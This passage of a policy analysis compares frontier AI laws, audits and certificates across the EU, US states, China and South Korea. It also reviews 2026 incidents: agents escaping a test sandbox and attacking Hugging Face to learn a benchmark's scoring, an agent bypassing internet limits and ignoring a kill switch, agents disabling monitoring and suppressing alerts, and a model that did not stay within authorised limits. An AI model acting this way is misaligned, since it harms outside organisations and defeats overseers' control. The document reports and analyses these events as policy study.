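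The state laws require more than the EU in another case. If Heron deceives its developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, the developer must report it even if it caused no harm. If the developer discovered this on 1 March, its reports to New York and Illinois would be due by 4 March and its report to California by 16 March. The Code lists mostly actual harms, so it might not cover a deception that did no damage. CSIS's conclusion that the EU covers a broader set of incidents is right overall, but not for this kind of warning sign.

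### Checking the model or checking the company

CSIS compares the laws on "third-party evaluations", a term that covers both independent testing of the model under the Code and independent auditing of the company under the Illinois law.

A company that has signed the Code doesn't have to use outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already considered safe, or if it can't find suitable ones. The AI industry argued that even with these exceptions, the requirement went beyond the AI Act. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the groups that drafted the Code, argued that companies shouldn't "grade their own homework".

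California and New York only require developers to describe how they use outside assessors and to disclose how far those assessors were involved with each model. A developer that used none could apparently comply by saying so. Legislators in both states considered a stronger requirement and removed it. The law firm Akerman criticised both laws for having no clear mechanism to verify that a developer follows its own framework.

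Illinois is the only one of the three states to mandate audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From January 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year to check whether it substantially complied with the law, including the requirement to follow its own framework. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff real responsibility. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents and to experts in model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

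Cooley (2026), another law firm, sees the audit as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work. That is fair for processes, but an auditor could truthfully report full compliance even if Heron's developer had set its biological threshold far too high. An evaluator who tested Heron might find the danger but not notice that the company had skipped its own safety review. No American state requires both kinds of check.

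CSIS worries that the Illinois law could discourage independent researchers from doing evaluations because they could face penalties. The law's text gives little basis for this concern. Its penalty clause applies only to large developers, although auditors must meet professional standards.

### Who decides what is safe enough?

The laws differ most on the level of safety they require. In California, New York and Illinois, a developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and the attorney general can sue it for not following them. None of these three laws sets a level of danger at which a developer must withhold a model. New York's original bill would have banned the release of models that posed too high a risk, but the final text leaves out this ban.

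The AI Act requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks whatever their own frameworks contain. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that don't comply. It can also conduct its own evaluation of a model, demand safeguards if it finds a serious risk, or require a provider to restrict or withdraw the model in the EU.

Suppose Heron can help a novice make a known pathogen, but its developer's framework calls for extra safeguards only when a model can help design a new one. If the developer releases Heron without those safeguards, it has still followed its framework, so California's attorney general couldn't fine it for a breach. The Commission, however, could argue that the developer had failed to mitigate an obvious risk.

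Such a case wouldn't be easy to win, because the Act doesn't specify how much mitigation is enough. The Code allows a signatory to go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable, but the signatory defines "acceptable" itself. The EU therefore has a legal standard that is independent of the developer's framework but imprecise, and regulators will have to work out what it means by applying it.

A developer's own framework is easier to enforce if it is specific. A court could tell whether Meta had kept its promise to stop development, but it would find xAI's statement about thresholds it "may utilize" much harder to enforce. The state laws therefore create more legal risk for a company that makes firm promises than for one that makes vague ones, which gives companies an incentive to weaken their wording.

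Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced its general promise to pause. The timing isn't good evidence that the law caused the change, since Anthropic gave other reasons. But the law wouldn't stop a company from weakening its framework to avoid liability. It requires the company to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change, but not to get anyone's approval.

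The case for the states' approach is that legislators didn't know where to set the thresholds, and a number written into law in 2025 might already be wrong. Employees, journalists and rivals can at least compare a published framework with what the company does. The ban on materially false statements makes it riskier for a company to publish a good framework and ignore it, although the company has a defence if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

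The fines also differ greatly. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million in the EU, but only $1 million per violation in California, or 0.01% of its revenue. Delaying a release by one week would probably cost such a company far more than a Californian fine for a single violation, while the EU maximum is large enough to affect a decision about a release. A state lawsuit could still hurt a company through bad publicity and the internal documents it might have to hand over.

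### China and South Korea

South Korea is closer to the American approach on scope. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, and a government decree set the compute threshold for its safety duties at 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers of systems above that threshold must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout a system's life and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry can order a company to correct a violation, and a company that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000). The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

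China regulates mainly the services that companies offer to the public. Under rules from 2023, a provider whose chatbot could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm. A technical standard published in 2024, TC260-003, sets numerical pass marks for a model's answers, which none of the Western laws do. At least 90% of sampled answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse.

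China's pass marks mostly concern political content, discrimination and other people's rights, rather than whether a model can help build a weapon. China addresses the most severe risks, including weapons and loss of control, in its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which is non-binding guidance.

### Why the laws resemble each other

One explanation is the "Brussels effect", the law professor Anu Bradford's term for the way EU rules spread to other countries. CSIS thinks it explains little here and prefers coevolution, in which the same people developed the various rules together.

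There is good evidence that the same people were involved in California and the EU. Bengio supported SB 1047 and then helped lead work on the EU's Code. Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, was vice-chair of another of the Code's working groups and co-wrote the expert report that Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes how SB 53's author then rewrote the bill to include the report's findings. Many companies and campaign groups also took part in both places.

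The differences between the laws also count against strong EU influence. If the states had copied the EU, their laws would probably include some of its distinctive features, such as the lower compute threshold, the power to designate small models or the coverage of risks to society, but they include none of these. California's 15-day deadline matches the longest one in the Code, but that could easily be a coincidence.

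CSIS traces the shared approach to President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The states did take their compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP from the order. CSIS's account is less convincing for the safety framework, which is the main thing the laws have in common. Biden's order had companies report on their training runs and tests, but Anthropic had published the first safety framework a month earlier.

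The Californian and New York laws both contain a finding that major developers had "already voluntarily established" the use of safety frameworks as best practice, but that not all developers were doing this well enough. Both laws made the practice compulsory.

The EU's drafters also had plenty of industry practice to build on. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (2025), a separate study from their grading of the frameworks, Stelling and colleagues searched the frameworks, model cards and other public documents of more than a dozen companies for passages matching each measure in the third draft of the Code. For most of the measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

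This shows that most of the Code had some precedent in the industry, but not that the companies already complied with it. A passage could be relevant without being a firm commitment, and Stelling and colleagues say they didn't assess legal compliance. Five companies could also have relevant passages on a measure while most of the more than a dozen companies had none. The Code and the companies' frameworks may have influenced each other, since companies were revising their frameworks while drafts of the Code were circulating.

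The state laws are similar because the states copied each other. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, approved the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, reports that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. Hochul signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026. CSIS calls this a "lock-in effect". Once California had a law that companies could accept, other states had an easy model to follow and companies had a strong argument against anything stricter.

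The lock-in isn't complete, since Illinois took California's text and added an audit requirement. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

The EU may still have influence by another route, because its rules could gain legal force in California without any legislator copying them. A company that sells Heron in Europe and California will probably want one framework that satisfies both. If it writes that framework to meet the Code and publishes it under SB 53, California's attorney general can fine it for breaking commitments it originally made for the EU.

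The agreement should carry less weight because the regulators did not reach it independently. Many of the same experts advised several governments, and the governments started from what the same few companies were already doing. If regulators in several places had independently concluded that safety frameworks work, that would be fairly good evidence in their favour. CSIS itself describes the shared measures as a minimum that everyone involved could accept.

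### Federal pre-emption and the White House accord

The state laws could lose much of their force if Congress passes a federal law that overrides them (pre-emption). Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 and dropped it. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs Congress to override it or the courts to strike it down.

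In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would pre-empt state laws on AI development for three years. CSIS regards the draft as another sign of agreement, because its section on frontier AI has the same main elements as the state laws. Companies would have one law to follow instead of several similar ones. The draft could also delay Illinois's audits. If the pre-emption took effect in 2027 and covered them, they couldn't begin until 2030.

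State laws differ in how they accommodate federal rules. California and New York can let a developer meet an equivalent federal standard for incident reports instead of their own. In Illinois, the federal standard must also match the state's rules on risk assessment and audits, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, but a developer that meets such a standard satisfies the whole Illinois law, not only its rules on incidents. California and Illinois also bar their cities from regulating frontier developers.

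The federal government has mostly relied on voluntary arrangements. After Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the White House considered requiring a government review before the release of the most capable models. Its executive order in June only set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government early access. But that same month, according to CSIS, the government used export controls to block non-US citizens from two of Anthropic's models. This was a much stronger intervention than anything in the state laws, and it didn't depend on a safety framework.

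On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

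The accord overlaps with what Illinois will require in 2028, and it could lead the six companies to hire auditors sooner. It would also address some of the weakest parts of their frameworks, since Stelling and colleagues gave most of the ones they graded a zero for internal audit. But a company can leave the accord or interpret it loosely without paying a fine. The accord also doesn't override the state laws, so all six companies, including Nvidia, whose main business isn't developing frontier models, still have to follow SB 53 if they meet its thresholds.

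## Do these instruments change what developers do?

Capability thresholds changed what a developer did in at least one fairly clear case. In August 2026, OpenAI stopped some of its work on GPT-6 Astra because the model might have reached the company's highest threshold for cyberattacks. Most of the other restraint that year followed an accident, a bad test result or a decision that no written rule required. The instruments had the least effect during testing, when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems.

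| When (2026) | Decision | Likely trigger |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic restricts access to Claude Mythos Preview | Test results, without a cyber threshold |
| By August | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | The break-in at Hugging Face |
| August | OpenAI stops work on Astra that doesn't meet stricter controls | The Critical threshold |
| By end of August | Anthropic halts outside cyber tests and pauses some training | Break-ins by its own models |
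| September | OpenAI pauses tool use in training and testing its best models | An agent that got past its restrictions |
| September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Alignment tests |
| November | Anthropic pauses general releases of new advanced models | Anthropic's own judgement |

### Break-ins during tests

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from an isolated environment where OpenAI was testing them and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. METR, which investigated independently, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had approved, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it, days later, according to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction,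 Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit in November.

One of the models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High for cyberattacks. That rating requires safeguards before release but not during development, so by itself it didn't oblige OpenAI to protect outsiders from the model during a test.

After retrospective testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards in its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. In its complaint, the state says OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes such safeguards when it experiments with models. There is a good reason to do this in some tests, because refusals can hide what a model is able to do. To find out whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, a developer therefore has to run it without safeguards on the tasks the developer is worried about. This creates a hazard of its own, so the test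 needs much stronger containment than a public product does.

The agents broke out while taking a cyber benchmark called ExploitGym. According to METR, the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the scoring worked, and less at stealing the answers. If so, the benchmark helped cause the attack as well as measuring the danger, because the agents attacked a real company to get a better score.

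California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) was already in force and required OpenAI's framework to cover the risks of using models internally. But nothing reported about the break-in comes close to the law's definition of a catastrophe, and it isn't clear that the attack counted as a critical safety incident, which OpenAI would have had to report. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has since asked for SB 53 to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation, to catch conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This closely matches what happened to Hugging Face, which suggests that OpenAI thinks the present law doesn't deal with such conduct properly.

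Anthropic had similar problems. At the end of July it disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest of them in April, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic had no cyber threshold, but even a good one might not have helped, because the immediate fault was in the test setup. An internal audit, which most of the frameworks leave out, would be more likely to catch that kind of fault.

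### What the companies changed afterwards

OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run or test in which a model could use tools. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools if the model is at least as capable as Sol. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

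OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the work it covers. It also reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security rules. Nobody outside OpenAI can check these claims, but they are better evidence of a real change in practice than new policy text would be.

The changes didn't solve the problem. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past limits on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* adds that the agent didn't respond when someone activated a "kill switch". The Associated Press'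 *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and that California later cited this disclosure in its lawsuit.

Anthropic was slower to accept that it needed to change. In mid-August it still insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By the end of the month, it had disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

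OpenAI had two thresholds for cyberattacks and Anthropic had none, but both companies paused some training after their models broke into somebody else's systems. The break-ins therefore explain these pauses better than the frameworks do.

### GPT-6 Astra

The framework seems to have mattered more for Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that staff had concluded the night before that they couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra. The company paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring every use of it as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a leading developer had publicly slowed a model specifically over cyber concerns.

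OpenAI gave both the attack on Hugging Face and Astra's test results as reasons for slowing down that month. Their effects are hard to separate, but comparing its rules for Astra with those for other models helps. OpenAI required monitoring of models as capable as Sol during reinforcement learning and evaluations. From 7 August, it required monitoring of Astra whenever the model used tools, including in ordinary internal work. Astra hadn't taken part in the attack, so the attack doesn't explain why OpenAI treated it more strictly than the models that had.

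OpenAI had committed in advance to safeguards during development at the Critical level, and it applied that rule as soon as it suspected the model qualified, without waiting for proof. This suggests that the commitment affected what the company did, although it might have been stricter with a more capable model anyway, especially three weeks after an embarrassing accident.

OpenAI also interpreted the threshold more broadly than it had to. The wording refers to exploits for unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public benchmark that tests whether models can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra did much better on it than Sol. Experts also had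 Astra attack a well-defended browser and operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

This is alarming, but two or three products are arguably not "many" critical systems. A company determined to avoid the designation could have argued that the evidence fell short, but OpenAI applied the designation on 1 September.

The designation didn't keep Astra off the market for long. OpenAI declared its safeguards sufficient the same day and began the release two days later, 27 days after the first warning. A limited set of organisations got access first, with paying ChatGPT customers and developers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Nobody outside OpenAI knows when it would otherwise have released the model, so outsiders can't tell how long the delay was.

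The threshold had a more lasting effect on what customers could do. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. It also warned that its safeguards might mistakenly block legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that a flagged task in ChatGPT may need the user's review, while one sent through OpenAI's API stops. Because these safeguards inconvenience customers, OpenAI probably didn't choose them only for good publicity.

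It is harder to judge whether the safeguards were good enough, because the framework sets no maximum acceptable failure rate. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber requests it was supposed to refuse, compared with 59% for Sol. Other filters and monitors can catch some of the requests that get through. But without a set limit, nobody can say whether Astra passed by a wide or narrow margin, or whether OpenAI would have held it back if it had refused only 80%.

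OpenAI also had to protect people from Astra acting on its own. It built tests, based on the July break-in, that gave a model the chance to attack the systems around it instead of doing its assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed and ran the tests itself. Because they closely resembled a failure it knew about, they are weaker evidence about failures that nobody has seen yet.

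### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse. The company had planned to release it in October but shelved it because, in internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relayed the news at the end of September.

No capability threshold covers this problem directly. OpenAI's thresholds measure how much harm a model could do, whereas these tests measured whether it would follow instructions. The two may be linked indirectly. OpenAI says a model with Astra's cyber capabilities must meet "a very high standard for alignment", because it could cause serious harm without any malicious user. If GPT-6.1 Astra is also at the Critical level, which seems likely for a successor, that rating would have made the alignment tests a condition of release.

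But OpenAI hasn't published a pass mark for those tests, so outsiders can't tell whether a rule blocked the release or managers simply decided against it. The news also came days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites. A company already facing that much criticism had other reasons to avoid releasing a model that might ignore its limits.

Still, this is probably stronger evidence of restraint than the first Astra decision. OpenAI gave up a planned release of a finished model because of a test result, when it could have announced new safeguards and gone ahead. Little more can be shown here about the published framework's influence, because its text neither required nor prevented OpenAI's decision.

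### Promises kept by many companies

Cases like these can't show what developers would have done without the instruments, because there is no identical company without a Critical threshold to compare OpenAI with. The sample is also biased, because a company may announce a pause but has no reason to announce that it stretched the wording of a threshold and carried on. OpenAI also ran most of the tests itself, interpreted the results and published them.

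By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories of the Seoul commitments had published a framework for severe risks, and nine of those 12 had published their first one after the summit. This suggests that a public promise with a deadline leads companies to write frameworks, although companies that were already planning one were probably also more willing to sign. The other eight signatories broke the promise or met it only in part, and apparently faced no penalty.

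*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises made in 2023, based on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. For protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those companies may have had security measures but good reasons not to describe them in public. Even a high score doesn't prove that the promise caused the behaviour, since some companies would have tested their models anyway.

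The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter limits on advanced AI, asks a panel of outside experts to grade companies for its *AI Safety Index*. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top overall grade, a C+, and no company got more than a D for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping far more capable systems under control. The grades combine what companies promise with what they do, so they don't measure how often companies break their promises. They also predate the break-ins and the Astra decisions, and OpenAI's C+ would have given Hugging Face little warning.

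### GPT-5.3-Codex and SB 53

The first public dispute under SB 53 began less than six weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. OpenAI treated the model as High for cyberattacks (*GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, 2026), the first time it had launched a model at that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards that its own framework required. Those safeguards are meant to keep a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

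OpenAI denied this, arguing that a High model needs these safeguards only if it also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the same documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

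Even if OpenAI is right about the wording, its defence depends on its conclusion that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The company says it has no definitive test for this, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

The Midas Project's best argument is that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before releasing the model. A framework can't bind a company much if the company may settle each ambiguity in its own favour on release day. Ten months later, OpenAI still doesn't seem to have published a version that removes the ambiguity, although SB 53 allows it to.

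California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no ruling or penalty seems to have followed. The dispute looked more important after the July break-in, because the missing safeguards were meant for models that act against their developer's wishes. But the break-in doesn't show who was right, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on other models.

In September, the Midas Project made a second allegation, this time about Astra. It said OpenAI hadn't published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This should be easier to resolve than the argument about GPT-5.3-Codex, because a regulator can look for the documents without measuring a model's autonomy.

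### California's suit against OpenAI

The most serious legal action so far relies mainly on much older laws. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the suit claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about the safety of its testing. It also claims that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a whole community or a large number of people.

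Neither claim is brought under SB 53, although the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices, so a claim under it can be based on a breach of another law. The state may have found it easier to argue that OpenAI misled people than to show that OpenAI broke its own framework.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies while assuring the public that it tested models under strict control. If a court agrees, a voluntary safety promise could have legal consequences even in a state with no frontier AI law, as long as the state punishes deceptive business practices. Companies might respond by keeping their promises or by making fewer of them.

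OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. These are reasonable points about OpenAI's conduct after July, but they don't address the claim that it should have monitored the tests properly.

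OpenAI still holds most of the facts. According to the complaint, the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is OpenAI's own count, and it doesn't mean there were 80 successful cyberattacks. Bonta's office sent a subpoena in September, but it says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If a state government with legal powers can't get a full list of incidents, a watchdog that relies on system cards has little chance of getting one.

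The fines would be small for a company of OpenAI's size. The state asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by both of the named defendants, the total would be $400,000. A court could count differently, for example by the number of misleading statements, and reach a much larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and a judge to order changes to its practices, which could affect its research far more. No court has ruled on any of this yet.

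Others are asking courts for rules that legislators haven't written. According to Tom's Hardware, Florida's attorney general sought a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI's frontier work unless it meets conditions that include third-party oversight. In the EU, no fine or formal finding against a frontier developer seems to have become public since the Commission's power to fine them took effect in August.

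Four campaign groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together in another suit from November, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), so OpenAI's objection that California singled it out doesn't apply there. The groups allege that AI agents submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to access Georgia's vote counts, and attribute both incidents to Anthropic's models.

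## What does a builder gain or lose by relying on one instrument?

A builder that relies on one instrument saves some work, but it can answer only one of the questions customers and authorities will ask. A safety framework shows what a company has promised to do about a dangerous model. A benchmark grade shows how a product responded to a set of prompts, and a certificate shows that auditors found the company's management system adequate. How much the missing answers matter depends on what the company makes, as three invented companies illustrate.

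| Company | What it offers | Training compute | Yearly revenue | Most useful instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron's developer | Access to Heron in the EU and California | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $2 billion | A safety framework, which the law requires anyway |
| A lending-software company | A credit-scoring product built on Heron, for European banks | None | $40 million | A standard that covers its own product |
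| An open-weight developer | A model that anyone can download | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $30 million | A safety framework, which no frontier law requires |

### A large developer in two jurisdictions

Heron's developer needs a safety framework in both California and the EU, but one that only meets California's requirements would fall short of the EU's Code of Practice, according to a comparison of the frontier AI laws by METR (2026). Under the Code, the framework must also deal with harmful manipulation. The developer must protect Heron's weights at least from outside attackers other than states, and from insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out of the company. California only requires the developer to describe its security practices and follow them. Before selling Heron in the EU, the developer must also send the AI Office a report that justifies accepting the remaining risk.

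If the developer wrote its framework only for the EU, it might publish just a summary, which isn't enough for California. It might also forget to send California a summary of the risks from its internal use of Heron, normally due every three months.

No law requires the developer to get a benchmark grade, but a good AILuminate grade might help it sell Heron for customer service, and getting one would cost little compared with a trial on human volunteers. The AI Office would have little use for the grade because, as *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the Code emphasises evaluations of specific risk scenarios. The Code also calls for outside evaluators for each new frontier model, with some exceptions, and at least every six months for the most capable ones. It recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release,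 so the developer should plan for about four weeks of outside testing.

Ziosi and colleagues found that most safety frameworks don't make clear whether the people responsible for risk get enough money and staff. An auditor for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would check resources, among other things. The main audit typically takes one to three weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, and the certificate lasts three years with yearly check-ups. But the certificate wouldn't replace the safety framework in California or give the developer a presumption of conformity in the EU.

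### What the work costs

Testing and safeguards probably cost a large developer far more than any certificate, but there is little public evidence of the amounts. One of the few available figures is OpenAI's estimate that monitoring takes about 20% as much computation as the work it covers. At that rate, if Heron's developer spent $100 million on computing for the training and tests it monitors, monitoring would add $20 million. The estimate covers only one safeguard at one company and leaves out staff and delays.

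Sources describe other costs without giving figures. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's stricter security took "substantial engineering work". In the same article, Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared specialises in AI control systems, says the rules OpenAI now wants could become a "moat" against smaller competitors, who would have to pay for the same staff, technology and committees. In 2025, when it was arguing for fewer state rules, OpenAI similarly wrote that large firms can absorb such costs but "early-stage teams often cannot".

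The risk that regulation will protect large developers from smaller competitors is less of a worry under the current law, which exempts developers with revenue of $500 million or less from most of its duties. It would matter more if California extended the rules to smaller companies. Kimura himself accepts that the new rules could favour OpenAI and still be necessary.

To operate a frontier model in Illinois from January 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement each year and pay a share of the state's administration costs. METR reports a penalty of $1,000 a day for operating without a current statement, or $365,000 for a full year.

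### A company that builds on someone else's model

Heron's safety framework is about the wrong harms for the lending-software company. It might cover what happens if Heron can help someone make a pathogen, but not what happens if the credit-scoring product turns down good applicants from one neighbourhood. The state frontier laws don't apply to the company either. Its main legal duties come from the EU's AI Act, which lists credit scoring as a high-risk use and will apply its high-risk rules to such products from December 2027.

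Even so, the company should read Heron's framework. Stelling and colleagues note that public assessments of frameworks help companies that build on a model understand the operational and legal risks they might inherit. New safeguards might block legitimate work, as OpenAI warned about GPT-6 Astra, or the developer might withdraw the model. If Heron's framework states when either would happen, the lending company can keep a second model ready. The company would have no such warning from a framework that mentions only "appropriate safeguards".

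Heron's benchmark grade is even less useful to the company. AILuminate doesn't measure whether a credit score is accurate or fair, so the company has to run its own tests. If the company retrains Heron on lending data, it may also take on what CSIS calls "light transparency obligations" in the EU.

A standard suits this company better, but the company has to choose the right one. ISO/IEC 42001 would give it policies on data, human oversight and incidents, and banks might like to see the certificate. But the certificate wouldn't show that the product complies with the AI Act. Vinod Dhiman, a technical programme manager, calls treating it as proof of compliance "a category error with liability consequences" (Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*). The European standard EN 18286 would do more for the company, because it carries a presumption of conformity with the Act's quality management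 requirements.

Getting certified mainly for a legal advantage is risky because the law can change. Colorado's original AI Act recognised ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as a basis for a legal defence, but the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026.

It's also hard to tell how many of the company's competitors have a certificate. ANAB, the American accreditation body for certifiers, opened its ISO/IEC 42001 programme in January 2024. ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, describes demand as "enormous" and reports that 15 certification bodies had applied. Those applications show that auditors expected business, but they're a poor guide to how many companies have been audited, because one auditor might certify two companies and another two hundred.

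### An open-weight developer below the thresholds

The open-weight developer has the fewest legal duties but the least control over its model after release. Its 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute is half the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a twentieth of the American one. However, according to CSIS, the EU's basic duties for general-purpose models begin at 10²³ FLOP, a fiftieth of what the developer used. The AI Act waives some documentation duties for models under a free and open-source licence, but the developer still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data.

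No frontier law requires this company to write or follow a safety framework. A framework would still be worth having, because the company can't withdraw the model once the weights are public. Before release, the company needs to decide which abilities would be too dangerous to publish, then test the model for them.

For a small model, the company can start with older hacking and biology benchmarks and run slower tests, such as an expensive trial with volunteers, only if the scores are high. The records would also help if the Commission ever considered designating the model as a systemic risk despite its size.

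A public benchmark grade has one advantage here, which is that a customer can download the weights and run AILuminate's practice prompts on its own version, whereas Heron's customers can't inspect the model behind the service. But the original grade no longer applies once someone retrains the model or removes a filter, and people who want to misuse the model have a strong incentive to make such changes.

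The certificate is probably the worst value for this company. Three weeks with auditors is a much bigger burden for a small team than for Heron's developer, and the certificate wouldn't cover the copies that other people run. It might still be worth getting if large customers insist on one.

### One piece of work for several regimes

Companies don't have to repeat all their work for each instrument. Heron's developer could use much of the same work to meet EU and California requirements and as evidence for an ISO auditor.

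| Work | EU Code | California | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment for a new model | Report to the AI Office before release, with reasons for accepting the risk | Published summary by the time of release | Evidence of risk assessment |
| Incident records | First report in 2 to 15 days, updates every four weeks until resolved, final report within 60 days after that | Report in 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Evidence that the company communicates incidents |
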